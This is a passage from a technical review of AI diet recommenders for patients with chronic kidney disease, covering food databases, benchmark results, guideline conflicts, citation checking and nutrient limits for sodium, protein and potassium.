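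The last step, a form of abstention, is the most important one for safety. Most search tools always return the closest item, even when it is a poor match. The service still can't recover a fact the user never gave. The man did not mention how salty his soup is, so the salted and low-salt versions match his description equally well, and the service would do better to ask him.

Liao and Li tested the service on 1,000 meal descriptions that they generated from survey recalls, containing 3,597 foods whose correct FNDDS record they knew. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned records that are correct, 0.879) and recall (the share of foods for which it found the correct record, 0.872), was 0.875. The correct record was among the accepted candidates for 94.2% of the foods, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong one of several near-duplicates. The score rises to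 0.914 if near-duplicates with matching energy and macronutrients (protein, carbohydrate and fat) count as correct. This looser score is no use to the man, because two soups can match on all of those and differ widely in sodium.

The service answered 96.4% of the 11,857 queries in NutriBench, a set of meal descriptions with known nutrient content, and 84.6% of those answers were within 7.5 g of the correct carbohydrate figure. If unanswered queries count as failures, the share within 7.5 g is about 82%. The unanswered queries were mostly about foreign meals.

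Liao and Li compare this with the best published result for a language model, 66.8%, which came from GPT-4o in a paper that first appeared in July 2024. Their own service uses a 2026 model for parsing and reranking, and they did not test that model without the database. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of looking the food up from the effect of two years of progress in language models. Both list only 8up.ai addresses, so they appear to be company staff testing their own product.

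On a test that other researchers built, the results were more mixed. Lemay and colleagues labelled 1,304 food descriptions according to whether each had a counterpart in a separate reference list of 256 foods:

| Foods | Nutrition Data Service | Lemay and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| 693 with a counterpart | 74.5% correct | 82.2% correct |
| 611 without one | 62.4% correct | 46.6% correct |
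| All 1,304 | 68.8% correct | 65.4% correct |

The service did worse on foods that had a match because it refused too often, with refusals making up 139 of its 177 errors there. Some of these refusals are defensible, because the benchmark accepts a link from raw broccoli to steamed broccoli, while the service avoids treating raw and cooked food as the same. A refusal is also usually less harmful to a patient than a wrong link. However, the service linked more than a third of the foods that had no counterpart, so it is only relatively cautious.

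### Links between databases

No single food table has every figure a diet planner needs. The Food and Nutrient Database for Dietary Studies (FNDDS), for example, does not list glycaemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar, so a planner for someone with diabetes has to link FNDDS to a table that does. Linking by name alone is risky, and copying everything into one table hides the source of each figure.

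Liao and Li instead use typed links between food records in different databases. Each link runs from one record to another and has a label for the relation. "Exact" means the same food. "Broad" means the target is more general, as when a record for home-made lentil soup points to plain "lentil soup", and "narrow" means it is more specific. "Close" joins related foods when neither includes the other, such as two brands of canned lentil soup. The service also records when no link is defensible. Each link has a confidence score, a justification and the versions of both databases, so a developer can accept only exact links for a risky nutrient and allow looser ones when an error would do little harm.

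Liao and Li asked another language model, Claude Fable 5, to check 500 of the 18,222 links to the glycaemic index table without seeing their labels. It judged 96.2% of the links defensible but chose the same label for only 77%. For links labelled "exact", agreement was 73.6%, and the most common correction was to "broad". This is a weakness because developers are most likely to trust "exact" links without checking them. No nutrition expert has reviewed the links systematically.

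The strongest argument for fixing the links in advance comes from a consistency experiment. Four Claude models each estimated the effect of one day's food on blood sugar for 50 adults, three times over. When the models had to find the glycaemic index table on the web and match the foods themselves, they gave the same figure in all three runs for only 21 to 77% of the items, depending on the model. With the service's fixed links, every run agreed. Without those links, two runs of one model disagreed on 86 of 422 foods even though they had downloaded identical files. For a tamale with chicken, one run used the published figure for plain tamales and the other treated that figure as not applicable.

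Either decision about the tamale is reasonable, but a patient who asks the same question twice should get the same answer. With a fixed link, an error affects every user every time, but somebody can find it and correct it once. A chatbot that improvises its matches has no fixed link to correct.

### Models that estimate with and without a table

*NUTRIMLLM* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate nutrients without a table. For energy, protein, carbohydrate and fat in NutriBench meals, fewer than 1% of the answers were missing or implausible. When the models were given only the name of an FNDDS food and asked for all 65 nutrients, their average error ranged from 49% (Gemini 3) to 75% (GPT-5), on a measure that also penalises missing answers. The error was even larger when they worked from photographs of meals. These models date from 2025 and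 newer ones probably do better, but the pattern makes sense, because the web has far more figures for calories and protein than for minerals.

Yan and colleagues count a missing answer as a failure, arguing that a clinician can't act on a blank any more than on a wrong figure. Liao and Li treat abstention as desirable, and they are right in the case of the man with the soup. If the potassium figure is missing, somebody has to look it up, whereas a plausible but wrong one goes into the plan unchecked.

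Portion size causes a separate error. Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, asked seven open models for the energy in 168 foods at nine exact weights, from a quarter of a typical portion to four typical portions. Energy should rise in proportion to weight, but in four of the models the estimates rose much more slowly. These four models were nearly right at the typical portion, but they overestimated the small portions by 47 to 130% and underestimated the large ones by 20 to 34%.

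These four models gave the energy per 100 g fairly accurately, with typical errors of 11 to 21%, but they didn't multiply it by the weight. When ordinary program code did the multiplication using each model's figure, the error at the extremes fell sharply. Riccio and colleagues measured only energy and did not test the large commercial models, but the fix is easy and should apply to potassium as well. One of the researchers owns a company that makes a food-logging app, though the company did not fund the study.

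Some systems look up nutrient figures in a database. Gouda and colleagues' FoodScribe uses a language model only to list the ingredients and their weights, then finds each ingredient in FoodData Central and scales the figures. When they first asked the model for the database's record numbers directly, it returned some that do not exist. *Nutri-ATLAS* (Kallakuri, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also looks up foods in FoodData Central, but it puts the figures into the prompt and has a small model, compressed to run on a robot, produce the total. In *CGU-ILALab at FoodBench-QA 2026*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the nutrients in recipes unaided and scored the estimates against the European tolerances for food labels.

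| System | Source of the figures | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | The model alone | NutriBench, 11,857 queries | 66.8% of answers within 7.5 g of carbohydrate |
| Liao and Li's service | Matched records | The same queries | 84.6% of answers within 7.5 g |
| Kallakuri and colleagues, best version | Looked-up figures, model does the total | NutriBench version 2 | 54.0% within tolerance for carbohydrate |
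| Gouda and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | Matched records, scaled by weight | 1,995 US meals from NutriBench | Average error of 70 kcal |
| Gouda and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same | The same meals | Average error of 101 kcal |
| Gouda and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 | The same | The same meals | Average error of 181 kcal |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model alone | 2,903 recipes | Within EU tolerance for 67% on protein, 54% on fat |

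The tests differ too much for a ranking, but the table shows that looking up nutrient figures doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kallakuri and colleagues' small model was given the right reference figures and still did worse than GPT-4o did without lookup. Gouda and colleagues' three models used the same database, but their results differed by more than a factor of two because a model still has to identify the foods in a meal and estimate their amounts.

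None of these scores covers sodium or potassium. Kallakuri and colleagues state that their recipe collection has no sodium figures, so they can't claim that a meal is low in salt. The recipes that Chen and colleagues used do list salt, but the competition did not score it. One of the competition's model answers lists the salt in 180 ml of unsweetened pineapple juice as 3.78. If that were in grams, the juice would be more than half as salty as seawater. The figure is probably milligrams of sodium under the wrong heading, and a model trained on such answers would learn the mistake.

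### Checking a record with arithmetic

Some errors show up without any laboratory work. Protein and carbohydrate supply about 4 kcal per gram and fat about 9, so in any record

energy ≈ 4 × protein + 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat

Požarnik Vavken and colleagues print the same record for provolone cheese twice. Both versions list 365.3 kcal, 26.3 g of protein and no carbohydrate per 100 g, but one lists 29.9 g of fat and the other 28.9 g. Protein supplies 4 kcal per gram and fat 9, so the protein provides 105.2 kcal. With 29.9 g of fat, the total is 105.2 + 269.1 = 374.3 kcal, which is 9 kcal above the listed figure. With 28.9 g, it is 105.2 + 260.1 = 365.3 kcal, exactly the listed figure, so 29.9 is almost certainly a typing error.

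An exact match like this suggests that the compiler calculated the energy with the same formula. The check therefore catches copying errors, but it can't show that the laboratory measured the fat correctly. It is also unreliable for foods high in fibre or alcohol. Fibre supplies much less than 4 kcal per gram, so the formula gives wheat bran about 360 kcal per 100 g, while tables list a little over 200. Alcohol supplies 7 kcal per gram, but the formula omits it. A large gap is therefore a reason to review the record rather than delete it.

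Other checks work the same way. Fatty acids can't add up to more than the total fat, and salt should be about 2.5 times sodium. Izzard and colleagues build such rules into a program that collects ingredient data from a language model. The program asks the model for each figure several times, takes the middle value, and tests the record against the rules. When a record fails badly, the program searches the web for evidence, because a model that has to fix its own contradiction tends to pick figures that add up whether or not they are true. On 30 ingredients, the typical error fell from 31.9% to 10.1%, at a cost of about $1 per ingredient. The same kind of arithmetic can be used to check the totals a model gives for its own meal plan.

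The energy formula doesn't include potassium, so the potassium in the man's soup needs a different check. USDA's general table lists roughly 680 mg of potassium per 100 g of dried lentils and 370 mg per 100 g of boiled ones. A program that uses the boiled record for his 200 g of dried lentils gets 740 mg instead of 1,360 mg, a serious underestimate for somebody with kidney disease.

The two records are also inconsistent. Lentils weigh about two and a half times as much after boiling, so the boiled figure implies about 925 mg of potassium per 100 g of dried lentils, more than the dried figure. Boiling can't add potassium, so at least one figure is wrong for his lentils, or the records describe different batches. By the boiled figure, his 200 g contains about 1,850 mg. The tomatoes add about 960 mg, at roughly 240 mg per 100 g. A bowl of his soup therefore contains about 580 mg of potassium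 by one record and 700 mg by the other, before counting any other vegetables or stock. Since too much potassium is the danger, a recommender should use 700 mg.

### A checklist for a nutrient source

- Method: did a laboratory analyse this food, or does the figure come from a label, a recipe calculation or another table?
- Version: which release is it, and when did anybody last revise this entry?
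- Country: do the samples come from the place where the user shops?
- Basis: is the figure for raw or cooked food, with or without the cooking liquid, and per 100 g or per serving?
- Missing versus zero: does the source mark nutrients that nobody measured, and does the software keep those blanks instead of turning them into zeros?
- Licence: may the developer use the data in a product and show users the figures and where they came from?

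## Choosing and vetting guidelines, knowledge graphs and web sources

A food composition database can show that a bowl of the man's soup contains about 700 mg of potassium, but not whether someone with his kidney function should eat it. A recommender needs medical guidance to judge that, and the quality of its advice depends on which guidance it uses and how that guidance gets into the system.

### How reference material reaches a recommender

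Language models learn some dietary advice from their training data, which mixes guidelines with blogs, adverts and forum posts. Developers can add to this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They can also leave the model unchanged and let it search a set of documents, a knowledge graph or the live web when answering a question.

| Route | What a reviewer can inspect | How to correct an error |
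|---|---|---|
| Training data | Usually only the answers, since most companies don't publish the data | Train a new model, or block the answer |
| Fine-tuning | The training examples, but not what the model retained from them | Edit the examples and train again |
| Retrieved documents | Every document, and the passages behind each answer | Replace the document |
| Knowledge graph | Each fact and, if the builders kept it, its source | Edit the fact |
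| Live web search | The pages the chatbot cites, which may change the next day | Block the site, since the developer can't edit the page |

For patients, a small document set or knowledge graph has the advantage that someone can check the material before anyone relies on it. That does not necessarily make the answers better.

### Llama 3 with heart-health guidelines

*Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement* (Parameswaran, 2025) tested this with Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, and dietary guidance from the American Heart Association (AHA). The document set had only 15,074 words and combined the AHA's 2021 scientific statement on preventing heart disease with healthy-eating pages from its website.

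The team cut the text into passages at its headings, and a second model turned each passage into a list of numbers (a vector), as Liao and Li's search by meaning does with foods. The program did the same with each question q and scored every passage d by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. Llama 3 then received the question and the five highest-scoring passages, with an example of a properly cited answer and instructions to refer the user to a dietitian or doctor if the passages did not contain the answer. The score does not depend on who wrote a passage, when, or for which patients, so people have to check these before adding the documents.

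The 30 test questions covered subjects such as cooking oils, sodium, eggs, alcohol and ketogenic diets, and a dietitian in preventive cardiology approved them. The team put each question three times to this system, to Llama 3 alone, to GPT-4o and to Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Three of the paper's authors scored the answers:

| Average score | Llama 3 with RAG | Perplexity | GPT-4o | Llama 3 alone |
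|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Reliability across repeats (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Harm (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Guideline adherence (0 to 2) | 2.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 11.1 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.0 |

Retrieval clearly improved Llama 3. The evidence from the comparison with the other two chatbots is weaker, because the differences in harm were not statistically significant. The test also favoured the retrieval system, because its answers were marked against the same AHA guidance it used as reference material, and those documents gave explicit guidance on 28 of the 30 questions.

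The reviewers counted many mild errors as "harm". These included firm advice to eat one egg a day, or three meals and two snacks, because it would not suit everyone. They also included a carbohydrate target of 55 to 60% of calories, where the AHA's range is 45 to 60%. It is encouraging that none of the retrieval system's 90 answers was rated harmful, but the questions were about general heart health, so the result is little evidence of safety for patients for whom one ingredient is dangerous.

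The system was still inconsistent. On 19 of 30 questions, every reviewer found all three of its answers appropriate. On 10 others, at least one reviewer found at least one answer inappropriate, and on the remaining question the answers were inappropriate altogether. Its answers also required an eleventh-grade reading level, while public health material usually aims for about eighth grade.

The man asking about soup and salt has high blood pressure, so a developer might think these documents suit him. The AHA encourages people to eat foods rich in potassium and separately warns people with kidney disease. If that warning is in a passage that doesn't resemble his question, it won't be among the five passages the model receives.

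### Fine-tuning on a food table

Nakamura, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children*, instead fine-tuned the same Llama 3 model. They wrote 2,481 training examples, one for each food in Japan's national food composition database. Each example contained a question, a piece of advice and the reasoning behind it, based on how dietitians and obstetricians make such decisions.

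Three registered dietitians then judged the model's answers to Parameswaran's 30 questions. On average, they found 18 answers (60%) appropriate before fine-tuning and 27 (90%) afterwards.

It's surprising that a food table helped so much with questions about fasting or alcohol. The model may mostly have learned how a dietitian presents an answer, with reasons and practical portions, and the test can't distinguish that from knowledge of foods. Nobody checked whether the model could recall the table's figures.

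Nakamura and colleagues compare their 3 inappropriate answers in 30 with the 1 in 30 for Parameswaran's retrieval system, and acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. The two counts also measure different things. Nakamura's dietitians rated one answer per question, whereas Parameswaran's team asked each question three times and put those with mixed results in a separate "partially appropriate" group. If those questions count as failures, the retrieval system failed on 11 of 30. The studies therefore don't show which method is more accurate.

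The developers prefer fine-tuning partly because retrieval can depend on an outside source that may change or go offline. This is a fair objection to live web search, but a document set of 15,074 words fits in a small file on the same computer. Fine-tuning is harder to maintain, because whenever Japan amends its food table, the developers have to retrain the model and can't be sure that the old figures are gone.

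Both studies use Llama 3, a 2024 model far behind current ones. A current chatbot would probably answer most of these general questions well without help, so the scores are out of date. Retrieved passages still have the advantage that a reviewer can read them, unlike a model's weights.

### The realfood.gov case

In January 2026, the US government released its dietary guidelines for 2025 to 2030. These are population guidelines, meaning advice for the general public. A Super Bowl advertisement in February sent viewers to realfood.gov, the website that promotes the guidelines. The site invited visitors to ask Grok questions.

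Mullin (2026), in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, gave Grok her age, height and weight and asked how much protein she should eat. Grok recommended 0.8 g per kilogram of body weight a day, the long-standing US allowance. The target on the site, HHS's *America's New Dietary Guidelines*, is 1.2 to 1.6 g. Grok's answer moved closer to that range after Mullin added that she strength trains four days a week. Grok also advised her to limit red meat, while the site's new food pyramid prominently features steak.

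Grok's advice was defensible. Nutritionists told Mullin that the higher target suits people who exercise regularly, which many Americans don't. The man with the soup weighs 70 kg and is not very active. He would eat 56 g of protein a day at 0.8 g/kg, and 84 to 112 g under the new target. Guidelines for his stage of kidney disease are close to 0.8 g/kg. If the government had made Grok follow the site's guidelines, Grok would no longer have contradicted the site, but the man would have received worse advice.

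The main fault was that the site sent people to the ordinary public version of Grok without connecting it to any sources. No fixed document determined the answers, so reviewers could not predict them.

Testing before launch would have exposed this quickly, since Mullin found the protein contradiction with one question. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* found that the box passed any question to Grok, which would also discuss the most nutritious part of the human body to eat. In STAT News's *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*, nutrition policy researcher Alyssa Moran said such models need a lot more testing before governments promote them.

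It was also unclear who was responsible for the answers, so a patient who received dangerous advice would not have known whom to tell. The health department (HHS) promoted the guidelines, a government design studio under the Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia built the site, and Musk's company xAI ran the model. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* reports that the White House and the two departments did not answer questions about why they chose Grok, whether there was a contract, or what safeguards applied. After Nextgov/FCW sent its questions, the site's wording changed from "Grok" to "AI", but the box still led to Grok.

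Gebbia also led development of America.gov, a general government chatbot that opened in September 2026. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that it was built with help from Grok and Google's Gemini. Its source policy is narrower, with a promise of answers "only from official government sources", as Gounder (2026) notes in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

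That is an improvement, but users still can't see the changes behind the answers. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election on its first day but declined to answer it on the second, for unclear reasons. If advice on potassium changed overnight like this, a patient would need to know whether the science, the source documents or the system's instructions had changed. A diet recommender should therefore keep a dated record of every change to its sources and who approved it.

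### Vetting a guideline

A guideline from an official body is a good start, but developers should also check that the body publishes how it reviewed the evidence, who sat on the panel and what interests the panelists declared.

The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine has sued over the new US dietary guidelines, alleging that beef and dairy insiders illegally shaped the recommendations, according to Zimmerman (2026), in *Trump admin's dietary guidelines face lawsuit from doctors' group*. This is only an allegation, and the committee itself campaigns for plant-based diets. The AHA also has a possible conflict, because it charges food companies for its Heart-Check mark. A developer who ruled out every issuer with a possible conflict would have few guidelines left, so it is more practical to record the conflicts and compare the advice with that of a body that doesn't share them.

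Contradictions within a single document are a particular problem for retrieval. Science-Based Medicine's *RFK Turns Food Pyramid on Its Head* quotes Dalia Perelman, a Stanford dietitian who also advised on the questions in Parameswaran's study, on one in the new guidelines. They keep the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories but emphasise meat and full-fat dairy, in portions that make the limit hard to meet. A person who reads the whole document may notice the conflict, but a retrieval system might return only the limit to someone who asks about fat and only the advice to eat meat to someone who asks about protein.

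The next check is whether the guideline covers the person, because correct, officially approved advice can still be wrong for a given patient. The *Food Health Claims Knowledge Graph* (2025) contains 260 EU-authorised health claims for food, along with the target population and scientific evidence. The EU authorises the claim that potassium contributes to the maintenance of normal blood pressure. A system that ignored the target population could use this claim to recommend potassium to the man with the soup.

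A system should also store the strength of each recommendation with its text. KDIGO, the international kidney guideline body, suggests that people with CKD eat less than 2 g of sodium a day. It grades this advice 2C, meaning a weak recommendation (2) based on low-certainty evidence (C). If the software stores only the text, the chatbot will present it as confidently as advice that rests on large trials. Parameswaran's reviewers objected to a similar error when the general chatbots gave a firm figure of 2,000 mg of sodium for people with heart failure, although the standard is to adjust the figure to the severity of the disease.

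Finally, guidelines go out of date. KDIGO's 2024 guideline replaced one from 2012, but many copies and summaries of the old one are still online. When a new edition comes out, the developer has to remove the old one as well as add the new one. If both stay in the document set, the five passages may come from either, because the similarity score doesn't take date into account.

### Checking that a citation supports the claim

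Chatbots often cite sources, but the citations can be wrong. In February 2025, researchers asked five popular chatbots questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and requested scientific references. They judged half of the answers inaccurate or incomplete (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*). They chose questions that resembled common misconceptions, which are harder than most of what people ask. Nutrition answers may be worse than average. *NutriSteppe-AI* (Salkhanova, Nabigazinova and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which 72% of 50 nutrition answers were ineffective or potentially harmful. This could be the same audit, since ten nutrition questions put to five chatbots would give 50 answers, so the two figures may not be independent.

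In Parameswaran's study, Perplexity cited eight Yelp pages, a runner's blog and three commercial websites when asked for heart-healthy snacks high in protein. The reviewers could not verify three of those twelve links. GPT-4o hardly ever cited a guideline properly, scoring 0.15 out of 2 for guideline adherence, although the prompt had asked for AHA sources.

The retrieval system's perfect score for guideline adherence is weak evidence that its advice followed the guidelines. An answer received 2 points if it cited a legitimate guideline with a working link, and the reviewers judged the content separately. The system cited an AHA source in every answer, including those to the two questions on which its documents had no explicit guidance. Although retrieval had given the model real sources, one answer about protein also linked to a made-up Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page. This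 did not lower the score because the reviewers tested only the links to guidelines.

People make citation errors too. Nakamura and colleagues mistakenly write that Parameswaran's retrieval system varied its sodium target from one attempt to the next. Perplexity did this, giving 1,500 mg, then under 2,000 mg, then under 2,300 mg, while the retrieval system's answers to that question contained no daily target. The paper they cite is real, the link works and the subject is right, so only someone who reads the source will catch the mistake.

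A careful system would therefore check each citation in this order:

1. Open the link and confirm that the page exists and has the title and issuer that the answer gives.
2. Find the passage that supports the claim, and drop the claim if there isn't one.
3. Compare the numbers, units and conditions in the claim with those in the passage.
4. Check that the passage applies to this user.

Ordinary code can do the first step and much of the third. For example, it would catch a carbohydrate range of 55 to 60% if the source has 45 to 60%. The second and fourth steps require a reader, which can be another language model, but a dietitian should check a sample of its decisions.

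### Retracted studies

Journals retract papers they no longer consider reliable, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice attached, but a model's training data may already include copies without the notice.

Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or had other known problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned the retraction or the errors. When asked whether claims from the retracted papers were true, the model answered yes about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and the papers came from many fields. A chatbot with web search can find a retraction notice, but only if it searches for one.

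Checking for retractions is easy when an answer cites a paper by its identifier (DOI), because Crossref, which registers most DOIs, offers a free database of retractions. The program can check every cited paper against this database each time it answers. This doesn't help with claims that the model learned in training and repeats without a source, which is another reason to require a source for any claim that affects a patient's diet.

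A retracted finding may still be true. In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted PREDIMED, the best-known trial of the Mediterranean diet, because the researchers had not assigned all the participants to diets at random. The journal published a corrected analysis at the same time, with similar results and more cautious wording. A filter that deleted every retracted paper would lose this trial, so the record of a retracted paper should link to its replacement if there is one.

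### Provenance in a knowledge graph

Min, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Knowledge Graphs for the Food Science and Industry*, explain that knowledge graphs built by hand contain few wrong facts but take an enormous amount of work. Most large graphs now rely on programs that extract facts from text, which introduces more errors.

A knowledge graph link such as "lentils, contain, potassium" has no room for a source, so the graph's builders have to attach one. Haussmann and colleagues designed *FoodKG* to show users the provenance of its information, or where each item came from. A format called the nanopublication records provenance for a single statement. In an example from Knowledge Pixels about FoodOn, a standard vocabulary of food terms, one block holds the claim, a second holds its provenance and a third holds the publication details. Each value needs its own provenance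 because values in the same column can come from different kinds of sources. In Salkhanova and colleagues' database, the added-sugar figures come from reference tables, recipe calculations or manufacturers' labels, depending on the food.

Abbasian and colleagues recorded the sources of the data in the knowledge graph behind their question-asking program. A separate register lists the issuing body, year, web address and level of evidence for the links between food properties and conditions. They also published a fingerprint of the USDA file they used, which is a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.

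The register matters because a few rules produce most of the graph. The graph has 60 food properties, about 2.1 million USDA food items and 21 million links (about ten per item) that mark a food as risky for a condition. Nobody can review them all, but if someone finds that the rule for one property is wrong, provenance lets them trace every link it produced and correct them all at once.

Provenance matters even more when a knowledge graph is extracted automatically. *VArify* (2026) presents a tool for checking answers against FoodAtlas, a graph that programs extracted from over 155,000 scientific papers. FoodAtlas stores an identifier for each source and, for facts from the literature, the sentence that supports them, so a reader can check a single fact quickly.

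A chain of facts is harder to check. One example in *VArify* is that oat bran contains linoleic acid, which is negatively correlated with high cholesterol. Each link may have a sound source, but no paper in the chain tested whether oat bran lowers cholesterol. It does, though mainly because of its soluble fibre. In the same way, a recommender could link tomatoes to potassium and potassium to reduced blood pressure, and so recommend more tomatoes to the man with the soup.

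A model can also misuse good evidence. In *UMAMI* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about food, a model identifies the foods in a picture, receives facts about them from a knowledge graph, and answers yes, no or that the evidence is insufficient. In some runs the researchers supply the correct foods, so any remaining errors come from how the model uses the facts. Developers of diet recommenders could use this method to tell whether an error comes from misidentifying a food or from faulty reasoning, since the two need different fixes.

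For the man with the soup, a useful record of one fact would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Keep sodium below 2 g a day |
| Issuer and edition | KDIGO guideline on CKD, 2024 |
| Strength | Weak recommendation, low certainty |
| Applies to | People with CKD |
| Exception | Kidney diseases that make the body lose sodium |
| Replaces | The 2012 edition |
| Approved by | Name of the responsible dietitian, with the date |

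When KDIGO publishes a new edition, the developer can search for every record from the 2024 edition, see which limits depend on it and find which patients received advice based on those limits.

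## Turning guidelines into checkable limits when they conflict

KDIGO's sodium advice for people with CKD is easy to turn into a rule because it already contains a number. Guideline Central's *Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* reprints the daily limit in three units: less than 2 g of sodium, less than 90 mmol of sodium, or less than 5 g of sodium chloride (table salt). These are nearly equal, since 90 mmol of sodium is 2,070 mg (at 23 mg per mmol) and 5 g of salt contains about 1,970 mg of sodium. The small differences are harmless, but a program that stored the 5 g as sodium would allow a patient two and a half times the intended amount.

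To check a meal plan against advice such as a sodium limit, a program needs the nutrient, the unit, the amount, whether it is a maximum or a minimum, the period it covers and the patients it applies to. Planners that use optimisation then include the amount in their formula as the upper limit for sodium. The limit is a hard constraint if ordinary code tests every plan and rejects those that exceed it, but a prompt asking for little sodium is not a hard constraint, because a language model may not follow it.

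A bowl of his soup contains about 490 mg of sodium, so it fits his daily limit if the rest of the day's food contains no more than about 1,500 mg. A program therefore can't judge one dish without knowing or assuming what else he eats that day.

The US National Kidney Foundation's *KDOQI Clinical Practice Guideline for Nutrition in CKD* (Ikizler, Burrowes and colleagues, 2020) sets a looser sodium limit of 2,300 mg. A plan with under 2,000 mg satisfies both limits, so the developer doesn't have to decide which panel is right.

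### Protein targets for the same man

Protein limits are harder to set. For adults with stage 3 to 5 CKD who don't have diabetes and aren't on dialysis, Ikizler and colleagues recommend 0.55 to 0.60 g of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, under close clinical supervision. They grade this 1A (strong, high certainty) for reducing the risk of kidney failure or death. For patients who also have diabetes, they recommend 0.6 to 0.8 g/kg a day, based on expert opinion.

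KDIGO suggests 0.8 g/kg of protein a day for stages 3 to 5 of chronic kidney disease, a weak recommendation graded 2C. NephJC's *The KDIGO 2024 CKD Guidelines* points out that this is close to the ordinary allowance for adults. In *The International Society of Renal Nutrition and Metabolism Commentary*, Kistler, Moore and colleagues (2021) worried that several targets would confuse people, and suggested 0.6 to 0.8 g/kg for all these patients, aiming for the lower end.

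To mark AI diet advice against a single range, *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026) accepted anything from the lowest American figure to KDIGO's. The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* set the general public's target at 1.2 to 1.6 g/kg.

| Source | Whom the target covers | g/kg a day | For a man of 70 kg |
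|---|---|---|---|
| Ikizler and colleagues | CKD stages 3 to 5, no diabetes | 0.55–0.60 | 38.5–42 g |
| Ikizler and colleagues | CKD stages 3 to 5 with diabetes | 0.6–0.8 | 42–56 g |
| Kistler and colleagues | CKD, with or without diabetes | 0.6–0.8 | 42–56 g |
| KDIGO | CKD stages 3 to 5 | 0.8 | 56 g |
| Göz and colleagues | CKD stages 3b to 4, for marking | 0.55–0.8 | 38.5–56 g |
| *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* | General public | 1.2–1.6 | 84–112 g |

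The general public's minimum of 84 g of protein is 50% higher than the highest CKD target. KDIGO also advises adults whose CKD may get worse to avoid more than 1.3 g/kg, which is 91 g for him. Most of the public range is above that limit.

The public guidelines tell people with a chronic disease, like him, to ask a health professional whether they need to adapt the advice. But this caveat comes seven pages after the protein target, so retrieval could easily miss it. A search that included his age might make things worse by retrieving the passage on older adults, which lists protein among the nutrients they need in equal or greater amounts.

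The disagreement between the kidney panels is harder to settle. Kistler and colleagues note that in the trials behind the American guideline, participants told to eat 0.55 to 0.6 g/kg generally ate more than 0.6. The trials therefore support prescribing that amount, but a program that enforced it exactly would impose a stricter diet than most participants followed. The evidence for patients with diabetes is even weaker. According to MDedge, a medical news site, KDIGO's panel on diabetes and CKD concluded that trials had not shown that protein restriction slows kidney disease.

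A range that covers both panels is sensible for marking answers, since either figure is defensible, but risky as an instruction to a planner. A planner that minimises cost would tend toward 38.5 g because protein-rich foods are often expensive, and Ikizler and colleagues recommend that little only with close supervision. Software that works without a clinician should aim for about 56 g. Even that is probably a cut from current intake, since US adults eat about 1 g/kg on average, according to the government background document that Mullin cites.

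His energy target is simpler. Ikizler and colleagues recommend 25 to 35 kcal/kg a day, depending on age, activity and other factors. Göz and colleagues narrowed this to 25 to 30 kcal/kg for people who are sedentary or at least 65, which gives him 1,750 to 2,100 kcal a day. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one because someone who gets too little energy burns protein for fuel and can become malnourished on a low-protein diet.

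### Limits that depend on a blood test

The kidney panels don't give a daily number for potassium. Ikizler and colleagues advise adjusting intake to keep blood potassium in the normal range. KDIGO (2024) advises limiting foods rich in easily absorbed potassium for patients in stages 3 to 5 who have had high blood potassium, or at times when the risk is raised. A developer who wants a checkable rule therefore has to make it depend on conditions such as the patient's disease stage and blood potassium.

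Göz and colleagues assign each patient one of four policies: restrict potassium, don't increase it, encourage it, or stay neutral. The choice depends on the patient's blood potassium, whether they have CKD, and whether they take an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug. The man, with a reading of 5.1 mmol/L and both other risk factors, would almost certainly be assigned "restrict".

His reading is very close to the cut-off. KDIGO warns that potassium results vary with the time of day, the season, the type of blood sample and the patient's medicines, so a second test might well give 4.9. A rule with a threshold at 5.0 would then change his diet because of measurement noise. It's better to treat a borderline reading as high until a repeat test settles it, and his CKD and ACE inhibitor are reasons for caution whatever the result.

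The source of the potassium also matters. KDIGO's *Top 10 Takeaways for People Living with CKD* (2025) gives rough absorption rates of 50 to 60% for plant foods, 70 to 90% for animal foods, and 90% for the potassium salts common in processed foods. He would absorb about 350 to 420 mg of the 700 mg in a bowl of his soup, but about 630 mg from a processed soup containing 700 mg from potassium salts. A limit on total potassium does not distinguish between the two, and food tables normally list only the total. A program can at least read the ingredient list and penalise products with added potassium salts.

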